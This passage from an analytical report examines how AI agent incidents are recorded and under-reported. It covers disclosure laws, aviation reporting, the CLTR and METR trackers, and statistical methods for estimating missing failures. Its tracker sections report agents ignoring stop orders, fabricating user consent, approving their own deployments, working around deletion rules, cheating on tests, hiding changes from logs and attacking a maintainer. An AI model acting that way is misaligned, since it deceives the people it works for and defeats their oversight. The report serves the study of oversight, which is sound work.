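Causes are even harder to find in public records than autonomy levels. CSET's early coding included a field for causes, but the categories were very broad. "Robustness", for example, covered any system that operated unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs, and 35 of the 100 incidents got that label. Ezell and colleagues mention two crashes of the same vehicle that caused similar harm, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A standard classification could easily assign both crashes the same harm and technical cause.

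Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that investigators of agent incidents need:

- Activity logs: the prompts, the web pages and other material the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions, and the times of each.
- System documentation and access: the exact version and settings, a history of recent changes and, after severe incidents, enough access to run the event again.
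- Tool information: what each tool let the agent do, how the agent gained access to it, and the tool's state before, during and after the event.

Public databases don't systematically record any of this, because they depend on what people choose to publish. Grigorev's post is unusually useful because it includes much of this information.

Even well-publicised failures can be reported without their causes. In 2025, researchers reported a flaw that let attackers extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but public advisories described what could happen without enough detail to explain why the assistant complied with the attackers' instructions. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the fix had removed the cause or only blocked one way of exploiting it.

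Developers have most of the missing information, but they gain little by sharing it, and their logs can contain trade secrets and customers' private data. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs and that developers keep the complete logs for investigators who request them. They also suggest keeping logs longer for agents that can do serious damage, such as those with access to someone's bank account. The logs may still leave the cause of an incident in doubt, because an agent's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it arrived at an action.

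When a supervised system fails, investigators need evidence about the supervisor as well as the system. After the Tempe crash, they had video of the operator's face. For a software agent, the equivalent would be a record of what appeared on the user's screen and how long the user took to approve the agent's action.

### What the law requires

A law can compel companies to disclose information they would not volunteer. In the table, the EU's deadlines come from the AI Act itself, and the two states' deadlines come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Most of the rest comes from Mengesha and colleagues' summary.

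| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems; providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | A handful of developers of the most advanced models |
| What triggers a report | A "serious incident", such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control |
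| Deadline | High-risk systems: usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for critical infrastructure. General-purpose models: "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Must individual reports become public? | No | No | No |
| Would the cancelled deletion count? | No | No | No |

The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so it excludes near misses. Mengesha and colleagues argue that it also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Grigorev's deletion would probably not have triggered a report under any of the three laws.

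One clause in California's law can capture a precursor to harm. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if no one was hurt. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category is narrow, but it is important to anyone considering removing human oversight, because a supervisor can't catch what a model successfully hides.

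The EU also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release and analyse what they find. In principle, that duty could cover interventions and near misses, which would make the resulting data more useful for forecasting than the reports of serious incidents. But the Act doesn't specify how to do the analysis, so one provider could log every cancelled command while another counted only complaints.

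Outsiders won't see most of this information. EU authorities have no mandate to combine the reports they receive or publish them. A bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define a much wider range of events, including hazards and failure modes, and prepare the way for federal reporting. McGregor expects a difficult political fight over the bill's terms and thresholds.

Publishing everything would also give companies a reason not to write down a near miss that nobody else noticed. Publicity can still push them to prevent harm. Allmendinger and colleagues note that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to disclose their safety records in financial filings.

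### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation deals with that problem by keeping the reporter's name secret. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

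NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 so that such warnings reach more people. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in accounts of what went wrong or nearly did. NASA neither licenses nor punishes them, and its analysts remove identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does punish them, doesn't use the reports as evidence and generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

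Such a scheme would be useful for AI agents because it would collect the events that stop at the disclosure filter. Even a single report can be enough. The United crew's experience, for example, was a useful warning without any estimate of how often pilots made the mistake. An engineer's account of a cancelled deletion could likewise alert other companies to a failure mode before one of them lost a database. McGregor argues that aviation reporting works because a first failure is seen as a chance to learn rather than a reason for punishment, and wants the same culture for AI.

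The incentive may not carry over to AI, though. Pilots can protect their licences by reporting mistakes, but software engineers have no licence to protect. Their employers worry mainly about being sued, and a regulator's promise not to punish doesn't bind private plaintiffs. McGregor cites a March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Lawmakers could bar the use of incident reports in court, but that might deprive injured people of the evidence they need.

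Agents would also produce far more reports than analysts could read, since users often interrupt agents for reasons unrelated to danger. A reporting scheme would need a narrow trigger, such as an attempt to delete or overwrite live data. Reports would be hard to keep anonymous, because investigators need to know the exact model version and settings, and there are so few developers that those details could reveal which company was involved.

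A confidential reporting scheme for agents would be good for discovering failure modes but of little use for calculating failure rates. NASA warns users of its own database that the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how common the problem is, since reporting is voluntary.

For now, McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers help turn them into engineering requirements, and governments to start with security incidents, where organisations are already used to sharing information. A company's internal data could include the records of interventions needed to forecast failures under full autonomy. But only the company deciding whether to remove its supervisors could then check the forecast.

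## Trackers that follow AI agents directly

News-based databases record an agent's failure only after a journalist reports it. Two newer projects collect evidence of agents' behavior without waiting for news coverage. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, searches the social network X for screenshots of AI systems misbehaving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a much smaller catalogue, drawn mostly from its own tests and from documents that AI companies publish.

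### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues at CLTR looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the system's user or developer doesn't want. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, which may be only covert or only misaligned, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop or falsely claiming to have saved a file.

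They worked through posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 in four stages:

1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (such as "bypass", "lie" or "yikes"), and included an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model threw out posts that clearly had nothing to do with scheming, with instructions to keep anything doubtful. It kept 183,420, or about 5%.
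3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

In the last stage, the researchers' software grouped posts with similar wording, then combined groups that named the same product and the same action within 60 days. A closer review of the larger groups followed. This stage made a big difference to some cases. For example, 112 of the 895 posts were about one agent that deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop.

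Some duplicates remained in the count. Five posts about Replit were counted as five incidents, although two described the deletion of the live database, two described the agent later wiping a codebase, and one was a round-up of several companies' agents. The database deletion happened in July 2025, three months before the study period began. The researchers acknowledge that their total may be slightly too high or too low.

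### What the scores mean

The score reflects how strong and credible the evidence of scheming-related behaviour is.

| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Unusual behaviour, but an innocent explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, with ordinary error the less likely explanation, but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful | 516 |
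| 6 | Strong evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | Very strong evidence of more severe or more clearly strategic behaviour | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, the minimum for inclusion, and a threshold of 6 would have reduced the total to 182. The scale also combines the quality of the evidence with the seriousness of the behaviour, so an incident can score 5 for a worrying act with a doubtful screenshot or a trivial act with a good one.

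In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which didn't include anything like that.

To choose a model for the scoring, the researchers had two human experts and nine language models score the same 52 posts. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large differences more than small ones. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude Opus 4.6 and the experts' consensus, which was usually the average of their two scores. The higher figure doesn't show that the model judges better than a person, because an average contains less random error than either person's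 score and is therefore easier to agree with.

A bigger concern is that the researchers picked the 52 posts themselves and included examples of every behaviour they wanted to find, whereas only about 1 in 200 posts screened in the real data qualified. If the model wrongly passed 1 in 500 of the rest (a hypothetical rate), about 365 of the 895 posts would be false alarms. A test on 52 posts is far too small to rule out that error rate.

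### A fivefold rise, then a dip

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, screened posts rose 1.7-fold and posts combining AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. The researchers estimated that incidents grew by about 47% a month. The estimate works out at roughly 27% a month after they adjusted for the volume of both kinds of post.

Chance can't plausibly explain a rise that large. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four other explanations: more capable models, wider use of agents, changes in what people report, and changes in how readily models misbehave. They don't claim to know which mattered most. Several new models came out during those months, as did OpenClaw, a free framework for running agents. Comparing the number of incidents with the number of posts helps adjust for general chatter about AI, but it doesn't measure how many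 more people had started using agents.

CLTR has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The figures from June 2026 onwards come from the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026).

| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
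| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

The July rate was almost the same as in February and March, so much of the near-doubling from June to July, which news stories led with, was a recovery from a dip. Since people were using agents far more by the summer, reports per task may well have fallen. The running total reached 1,664 by 9 August. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) puts more than 1,600 incidents in 2026 alone, though it is unclear whether the total also includes the last months of 2025.

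Most of these incidents did no significant harm, but the Observatory's researchers told reporters that a growing share involved more severe deception. In several recent cases, an agent fabricated its user's consent and then acted on it. Such cases make approval logs less reliable, because a log may include a person's approval of an action that no person saw. An analyst would then record a supervised failure, and perhaps blame the supervisor, when the agent had in effect been working alone.

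The Observatory's numbers also appear in other trackers. The OECD monitor turned news coverage of the July figures into an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which added more than 300 incidents to its database as a single event.

### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use inside their own companies. The cases come from three sources:

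- METR's own tests of models that the companies shared supplied 18. METR found over 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating and kept the ones that seemed most interesting.
- Public documents supplied 24. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which are reports on a new model's testing and behaviour, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 occurred in real use.
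- Companies in the pilot shared the other 2 anonymously.

Nearly half of the catalogue therefore comes from what one company chose to publish. Ranking companies by their number of entries would penalise the most open one.

METR grades each case on two four-tier scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its assigned scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. The tiers depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They run from staying within the bounds of the task, through getting around routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. A language model then ranks the cases within each tier.

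Of the 44 cases, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the company had applied it.

This is encouraging for a company that plans to replace a human supervisor with automated checks on the agent's logs. It also partly reflects how the cases were found, since an agent that successfully erased its traces would be unlikely to appear in any catalogue. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't notice.

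The pilot's terms could leave further gaps because companies were allowed to withdraw without public notice and to redact or anonymise their own information. METR also admits that the need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions. It stands by its conclusions and notes that the companies had no right to approve the published report, but wants clearer rules on disclosure next time.

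### Grading by the oversight needed

The CLTR study scores harm separately, from 0 to 6, based largely on how much work the damage caused. An incident scores 2 if someone could fix it by routine means and 3 if it took specialist help or a lot of extra effort. The scale describes what happened reasonably well, but it is a poor guide to what would happen without a supervisor. An agent that wipes a test database might score 1 or 2, while the same mistake on a live system might score 4.

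Someone who is deciding whether to remove a supervisor needs to know which failures the remaining checks would catch. METR's approach comes much closer to answering that. Suppose a company stops having a person review an agent's work but keeps software that scans its logs (the three events are invented):

| Event | Harm at the time | Least oversight that reveals it | After the reviewer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
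| The agent deletes a live table and reports that it did | Four-hour outage | Reading the agent's report | The log scan can still reveal it |
| The agent runs half the tests and reports that all of them passed | None | Comparing the report with the log | Revealed only if the scan makes that comparison |
| The agent makes a forbidden change and removes it from the log | None | An investigation using records the agent can't alter | Missed |

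For a forecast, the last event is the most alarming because the company's new arrangement has no safeguard against it. A harm scale would instead rank the outage highest and treat the other two events as trivial.

METR's tiers need some adapting for this purpose because they treat catching an agent and stopping it as alternatives. A log scan that reports a deletion a minute later can't stop an agent like the one at PocketOS, which finished in nine seconds. An analyst should record separately what would have revealed the event and what would have prevented it.

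The catalogue also excludes honest mistakes. Grigorev's agent had his permission, so its deletion would score very low for overreach or deception. An analyst can still apply the same grading idea to mistakes. Someone would have had to check the inventory before approving the command to stop that deletion, which takes much more effort than reading a prompt. A technical block on deleting live databases would have prevented it with or without a supervisor.

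### Mistake or intent

The CLTR study lists as a scheming-related incident a deletion that matches Grigorev's in every detail, including the two and a half years of student work. The study merged eight posts into this one incident. Someone who saw only a screenshot of the command could easily have missed that Grigorev had approved it.

To prevent this, the scoring model was instructed to treat a case as an ordinary error when in doubt and to choose the lower of two scores when undecided. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that these instructions can't fully solve the problem, because the line between a model that is "bad at following instructions" and one that pursues other goals is blurred. They add that the most harmful cases in their data are among the hardest to attribute to scheming. A misunderstanding is enough to explain one of these cases, in which Google's coding agent Antigravity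 responded to a request to clear a cache by deleting everything on the user's drive, including years of photographs.

Other cases are harder to explain as misunderstandings. One agent recognised that a rule prevented it from deleting files and found another way to delete them. Another wrote its own approval to deploy a website, deployed it, and then said the user had sent the approval. Even in these cases, much of the evidence can come from the agent's written reasoning, which isn't always reliable. The researchers give more weight to what agents did than to what they wrote, and they expect misunderstanding to become a less convincing explanation as models get better at understanding instructions. METR has full transcripts of its own tests, but it warns that many public accounts contain too little information to grade with confidence.

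The distinction matters for forecasting because the two kinds of failure respond differently to supervision. A misunderstanding is about as likely whether or not anyone is watching closely, so a failure rate measured under supervision may still hold once supervision ends. An agent that conceals its actions is more likely to misbehave where it expects nobody to look, so its supervised record could be clean because it was being supervised.

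### What people post, and what nobody counts

CLTR's incidents come from users who found an agent's behaviour surprising enough to share. If people get used to agents ignoring instructions, they may post about it less even if it happens just as often. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that X has a high proportion of technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, that many developers can't share their employers' transcripts, and that less technical users may not recognise an incident when they see one. They conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, and suggest searching Reddit and GitHub as well.

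For forecasting, one clear advantage of this method over news-based databases is that it can include incidents that harmed no one and caused no outage. For example, it can include a command that a user cancelled in time, if the user shares a screenshot. But someone has to be there to take the screenshot, so the method will probably miss more incidents as people leave agents to work unattended. The scoring model records the product, the harm and the type of evidence for each post, but has no field for how closely anyone was supervising the agent.

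Screenshots are also easy to fake. The researchers consider links to shared chats much more reliable, because users can't alter them, but these links rarely cover agents that work outside a chat window. The scoring model can only check whether a screenshot's content looks plausible, so it can miss a careful forgery. The researchers compare their data with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. Nobody can verify every Yellow Card report, but a cluster of similar ones is still a reason to investigate. This comparison is a fair defence of using the CLTR data to find patterns, but it doesn't help much with a single dramatic case, which someone should confirm with the user before relying on it.

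Neither tracker measures exposure, which the CLTR researchers say they would need to estimate how prone models are to scheming. METR presumably knows how many attempts its own tests involved, but dividing its 18 cases by that number would not give a failure rate, because METR kept only the most interesting cases.

The companies hold far more evidence than either tracker. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report that Parekh (2026) discusses in *AI*. The Observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. To estimate failure rates, researchers would also need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and how many of those tasks a person was watching.

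## Estimating how many incidents are missing

Every record of AI incidents is incomplete. The total could be estimated by multiplying the number of reports by a correction factor, but that factor can't be calculated from the reports alone. Ten reports could come from 10 failures that were all recorded, or from 1,000 failures of which 1% were recorded. A company might accept 10 failures but withdraw the agent over 1,000.

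Waiting for more reports won't show how many failures are missing, since 100 reports could come from 100 failures or 10,000. Statisticians say the total is not identifiable from the count. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that an analyst who looks for the best-fitting total anyway will always find that nothing is missing. Ten reports are certain if 10 failures occur and all are reported, but exactly 10 reports will appear only about 13% of the time if 1,000 failures occur and each has a 1% chance of being reported. The best fit to 10 reports is therefore 10 failures, however many times the agent actually failed. Larger totals are hard to distinguish from one another, because 100 failures with 10% reporting fit about as well as 1,000 with 1%.

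The missing information has to come from a second list, from an audit that searches for failures directly, or from an assumption.

### Comparing two lists

Biologists have long estimated fish populations using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later fish again. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. The method also works on lists of incidents, where an entry on one list serves as the mark.

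Suppose one list has 40 incidents, another has 60, and 12 appear on both (invented figures). The shorter list contains 12 of the longer list's 60 incidents, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there must be 200. This is the Lincoln-Petersen formula:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of shared incidents. The formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and with no overlap it gives no answer at all. Chapman's version reduces the first problem and avoids the second:

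*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = 41 × 61 / 13 − 1 ≈ 191

Together, the lists contain 88 different incidents, so more than half would be missing from both. The estimate is quite uncertain, because chance affects which incidents end up on each list. Even if all the method's assumptions hold, the 95% confidence interval for the total in this example runs from about 140 to 320 incidents.

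The Lincoln-Petersen estimate assumes that the analyst can tell when two entries describe the same incident. If the analyst overlooks 4 of the 12 matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 300. Matching AI incidents is hard because the databases differ in scope and in the details they record, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) shows for AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. Databases also differ in what they count as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had. An analyst would have to regroup a list that recorded each victim separately before comparing it with the registry.

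### Lists that share their sources

The method also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor clearly violate this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think it likely that the two draw on substantially overlapping sources. An incident reported in a major newspaper has a good chance of entering both, while one that no newspaper covers will probably enter neither. This makes the overlap larger than it would be if the lists were independent, so the estimate is too low. In an extreme case, if the AI Incident Database were compared with MIT's tracker, which reuses its reports, every incident on the tracker would also be in the database, and the estimate of missing incidents would be zero.

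Disease registers have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often the people who notify the other registers. It recommends using at least three sources, but only one of the studies it reviewed used three.

Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, offer a way to see how much dependence matters. With two lists, their formula becomes

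missing incidents = odds ratio × (only on list 1 × only on list 2) / on both

The odds ratio compares the odds of being on the second list for incidents that are on the first and for incidents that aren't. It is 1 if the lists are independent and higher if they tend to include the same incidents. In the invented example, 28 incidents are only on the shorter list and 48 only on the longer one:

| Odds ratio | Missing incidents | Total |
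|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56 | 144 |
| 1 | 112 | 200 |
| 3 | 336 | 424 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 1,208 |

Every row fits the two lists perfectly, so we can't tell from the lists which one is right. Sun and colleagues suggest using knowledge of the sources to set defensible limits on the odds ratio, then reporting the full range of totals those limits produce. They used this approach to estimate how many people inject drugs in Brussels.

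Two lists with separate sources can still overlap more than independent lists would when some incidents are much easier to notice than others. As an invented example, suppose 100 dramatic failures each have a 60% chance of appearing on each list, and 900 quiet ones each have a 2% chance. Each list will have about 78 incidents, with about 36 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 170 when the true total is 1,000.

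*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) makes separate estimates for groups of incidents recorded by several reporting systems. Estimating each kind of failure separately in this way works for the dramatic failures but usually not for the quiet ones. The lists would share only 0.36 quiet failures on average, so there would usually be no overlap from which to calculate an estimate.

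A third list allows an analyst to estimate how pairs of lists depend on each other, but only by assuming something about all three together that the data can't confirm. The estimate of how many are missing can also depend heavily on a few entries. In an illustration by Sun and colleagues, three lists include 51 people out of 100, and one person is on all three. The usual three-list formula estimates that 74 people are missing, although the true number is 49. If two people were on all three lists and the other counts were unchanged, the estimate would be 148.

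It may be more useful to merge the lists that depend on each other and compare the result with a very different source. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* merged two official sources of death records because they were highly interdependent, then compared the merged list with church records. For AI agents, an analyst could merge the news-based databases and compare them with CLTR's collection of posts from X. A company's support tickets would be a better comparison, because journalists write about posts that spread widely, so the posts are not fully independent of the news.

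These methods cannot count failures that have no chance of appearing on any list. If agents also attempted 5,000 deletions that users cancelled and never mentioned, the two invented lists would not change and the estimate would still be 200.

No one appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues advise against producing any estimate when no assumption about the missing cases can be defended, and that is probably the right advice for the news-based databases.

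### A floor instead of an estimate

The databases can still supply a minimum. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) treat the AI Incident Database as a "known floor" and say that the true frequency of AI failures inside companies is unknown, because firms fear that disclosing failures would hurt their reputations. Raw counts can overstate the number of incidents, so they need cleaning before they can serve as a minimum. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained, which they counted as four harms.

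Mengesha and colleagues then made an estimate from other sources. OpenAI had published the share of its users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, and how often its models responded badly. They combined these figures with estimates of chatbot use and arrived at about 4 million inadequate responses in 2025. This estimate counts a different kind of event from the three cases, which involved suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI's figures provided information about frequency that news reports could not.

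### How medicine measures the shortfall

Medical researchers often measure under-reporting by searching directly for harm, then checking how much of it was reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the harmful reactions found had never reached the official reporting scheme. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

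That range produces very different corrected counts. If 18% of reactions are reported, each report stands for about 5.6 reactions. At 6% it stands for about 17, and at 2% for 50. Ten reports could therefore mean anything from 56 to 500 reactions, even within the middle half of the studies.

An analyst also cannot assume that people report the serious cases. In the general-practice studies that compared all reactions with serious ones, median under-reporting was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In the hospital studies, it was 95% for serious reactions. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. At one Australian centre, 71.6% of severe skin reactions were reported.

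*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes an audit of a Swedish hospital with about 650 beds. Every month for four years, nurses read 20 randomly chosen patient records, looked for signs of harm caused by care, and made the final decision on each case with a doctor. They found 271 harmful events in 960 records. The team then searched the hospital's voluntary reporting system for these events and found 17 of them (6.3%).

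Comparing the total number of reports with the estimated number of harmful events would have greatly overstated how much harm staff reported. Hospital staff filed 24,834 reports in those years, including near misses, and patients suffered about 36,000 harmful events if the sample was typical. Dividing the first number by the second would have given a reporting rate of about 69%, but most of the reports evidently concerned something else. Only tracing individual events showed that staff had reported little of the harm. An AI company that receives many incident reports could overestimate its reporting rate in the same way.

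American hospitals have done better, at least by a broader measure. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), looked for known cases of harm in the hospitals' surveillance systems and found that about half were missing. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that in 46% of the missed cases, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm. An earlier review, in 2012, found that hospitals missed 86%, according to TechTarget. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that hospitals reported only 5 of the 15 captured events that rules required them to report to outside authorities.

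Applying any of these percentages to AI would be a mistake. They vary enormously within medicine by type of harm, country and year. They also describe how often trained staff report incidents in institutions with patient records and established reporting channels, whereas a public AI database depends on users complaining and journalists noticing. A fatal robotaxi crash will almost certainly be recorded, but the chance that a cancelled command is recorded may be far below 6%. Even the medical audits could find only harm that left a trace in the notes.

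### Auditing an agent's logs

A company could copy the method, though, by drawing a random sample of agent sessions, having reviewers look for one defined failure mode, and checking whether each case they find is in the incident record. In an invented example, reviewers read 2,000 sessions and find 20 attempts to delete live data, 3 of which are in the record. The estimated reporting probability is then 15%, but with only 20 cases the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%.

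For common failures, the audit not only corrects the reports but also estimates the failure rate directly. Finding 20 attempts in 2,000 sessions gives an estimate of 1%. The rate of rare failures is harder to estimate. If the agent tried to delete live data once in every 10,000 sessions, a sample of 2,000 would probably contain no attempts.

Hospitals reduce the work in such searches by looking for triggers, such as an abnormal laboratory result, that suggest harm may have occurred. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* explains how triggers are used to select records for full review. Software could similarly pick out every session in which an agent ran a delete command on a live system. It would still be worth reading a sample of the sessions without triggers to find out what the triggers miss.

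Another option is to plant harmless test events. Anthropic used planted commands to measure how often testers refused them. A company could similarly count how many planted failures its staff report, provided the staff don't know which events are tests. That would measure how often staff report failures internally, but not how likely a failure is to become public.

### When there are no reports at all

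Operators who want to remove a supervisor often cite the absence of reported serious failures. If none are reported in *n* tasks and reporting is complete, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. If each failure has only probability *q* of being reported, the expected number of reports is multiplied by *q*, and the limit rises to about 3/(*nq*).

Incomplete reporting therefore has the same effect as less experience. For 30,000 tasks without a report:

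| Reporting probability | Equivalent number of fully observed tasks | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 30% | 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 6% | 1,800 | 1 in 600 |
| 1% | 300 | 1 in 100 |

If the reporting probability could be close to zero, an empty record sets no useful limit at all.

A supervisor weakens the evidence further. Suppose the record is meant to include only actual harm, the supervisor prevents 95% of it, and 6% of the remainder is recorded. The 30,000 tasks then provide as much evidence as 30,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 90 fully observed tasks without a supervisor, and the upper limit on the rate of harm under full autonomy is 1 in 30 tasks. An agent that would cause harm at that rate when unsupervised could still have a reasonable chance of a supervised record with no incidents.

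The calculation assumes that every failure is equally likely to be recorded. If a few customers report every failure and the others report none, the limit applies only to the kind of work those few customers do. Applying it to all customers requires showing that the other customers do similar work.

### Failures that are easier to report

Under-reporting would be less of a problem if it affected all failure modes equally. The totals would be wrong, but the most frequent failure would still have the most reports. When the reporting probability differs, the order can change:

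| Failure mode (invented figures) | Reports | Reporting probability | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion of a live database | 30 | 30% | 100 |
| Silent defect in code | 5 | 0.5% | 1,000 |

A company that ranked its risks by number of reports would work on deletions first, although silent defects are ten times as common. That might still be the right choice if a deletion does much more damage. Multiplying both counts by 17, based on the medical studies, would make the figures look more realistic but would not correct the ranking.

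An analyst can test a ranking without knowing either probability. There are six times as many reports of deletions as of silent defects, so the order reverses only if a deletion is more than six times as likely to be reported as a silent defect. That seems quite possible, since a deletion takes a service offline and a silent defect may look like an ordinary bug. A reversal would be much harder to believe if the counts differed by a factor of 500.

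Incident counts are most distorted for failures that supervisors catch. *The Agent Incident Registry* warns that people seldom report cases where a safeguard worked, and that its counts reflect who publishes more than how often failures occur. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise expect news-based databases to over-represent large English-speaking companies. A ranking of failures based on such sources will tend to put caught failures near the bottom, even though they increase most when supervision ends.

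### Giving a range

Because the reporting probability is so uncertain, showing results for several values of it is better than publishing one corrected number. Suppose a company has 12 reports of a failure from 400,000 tasks and will not allow unattended work if the failure occurs more than 10 times per 10,000 tasks (these figures are also invented).

| Reporting probability | Estimated failures | Failures per 10,000 tasks |
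|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 120 | 3 |
| 3% | 400 | 10 |
| 1% | 1,200 | 30 |

The table shows that the estimated rate is acceptable if the reporting probability is above 3%, and people can investigate whether it is. However, a process that averages 21 reports could plausibly have produced only 12 by chance. Allowing for that raises the break-even probability to about 5%.

If an audit matched the Swedish hospital's result, with 17 of 271 events reported, it would place the reporting probability between about 4% and 10%. That range is entirely above the 3% threshold but extends below the more cautious 5% threshold, so the company would need a larger audit or a period of closer monitoring before it could be confident. Without an audit, whoever chooses the range should justify its limits, because a range of 10% to 40% would have made this agent look safe by leaving out the rows with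 lower reporting probabilities.

Sometimes the range is too wide to support a conclusion. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate if experts' plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100. By that standard, a reporting probability between 1% and 40% still allows a rough estimate, but one between 0.1% and 40% does not. With the wider range, a company can conclude only that it has at least 12 failures and needs better records.

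### Reports that arrive late

Some incidents are missing only because they have not been reported yet. Mengesha and colleagues note that news articles about an incident often appear days, months or even years after it. The most recent months in a database therefore nearly always look safer than they will once the remaining reports arrive.

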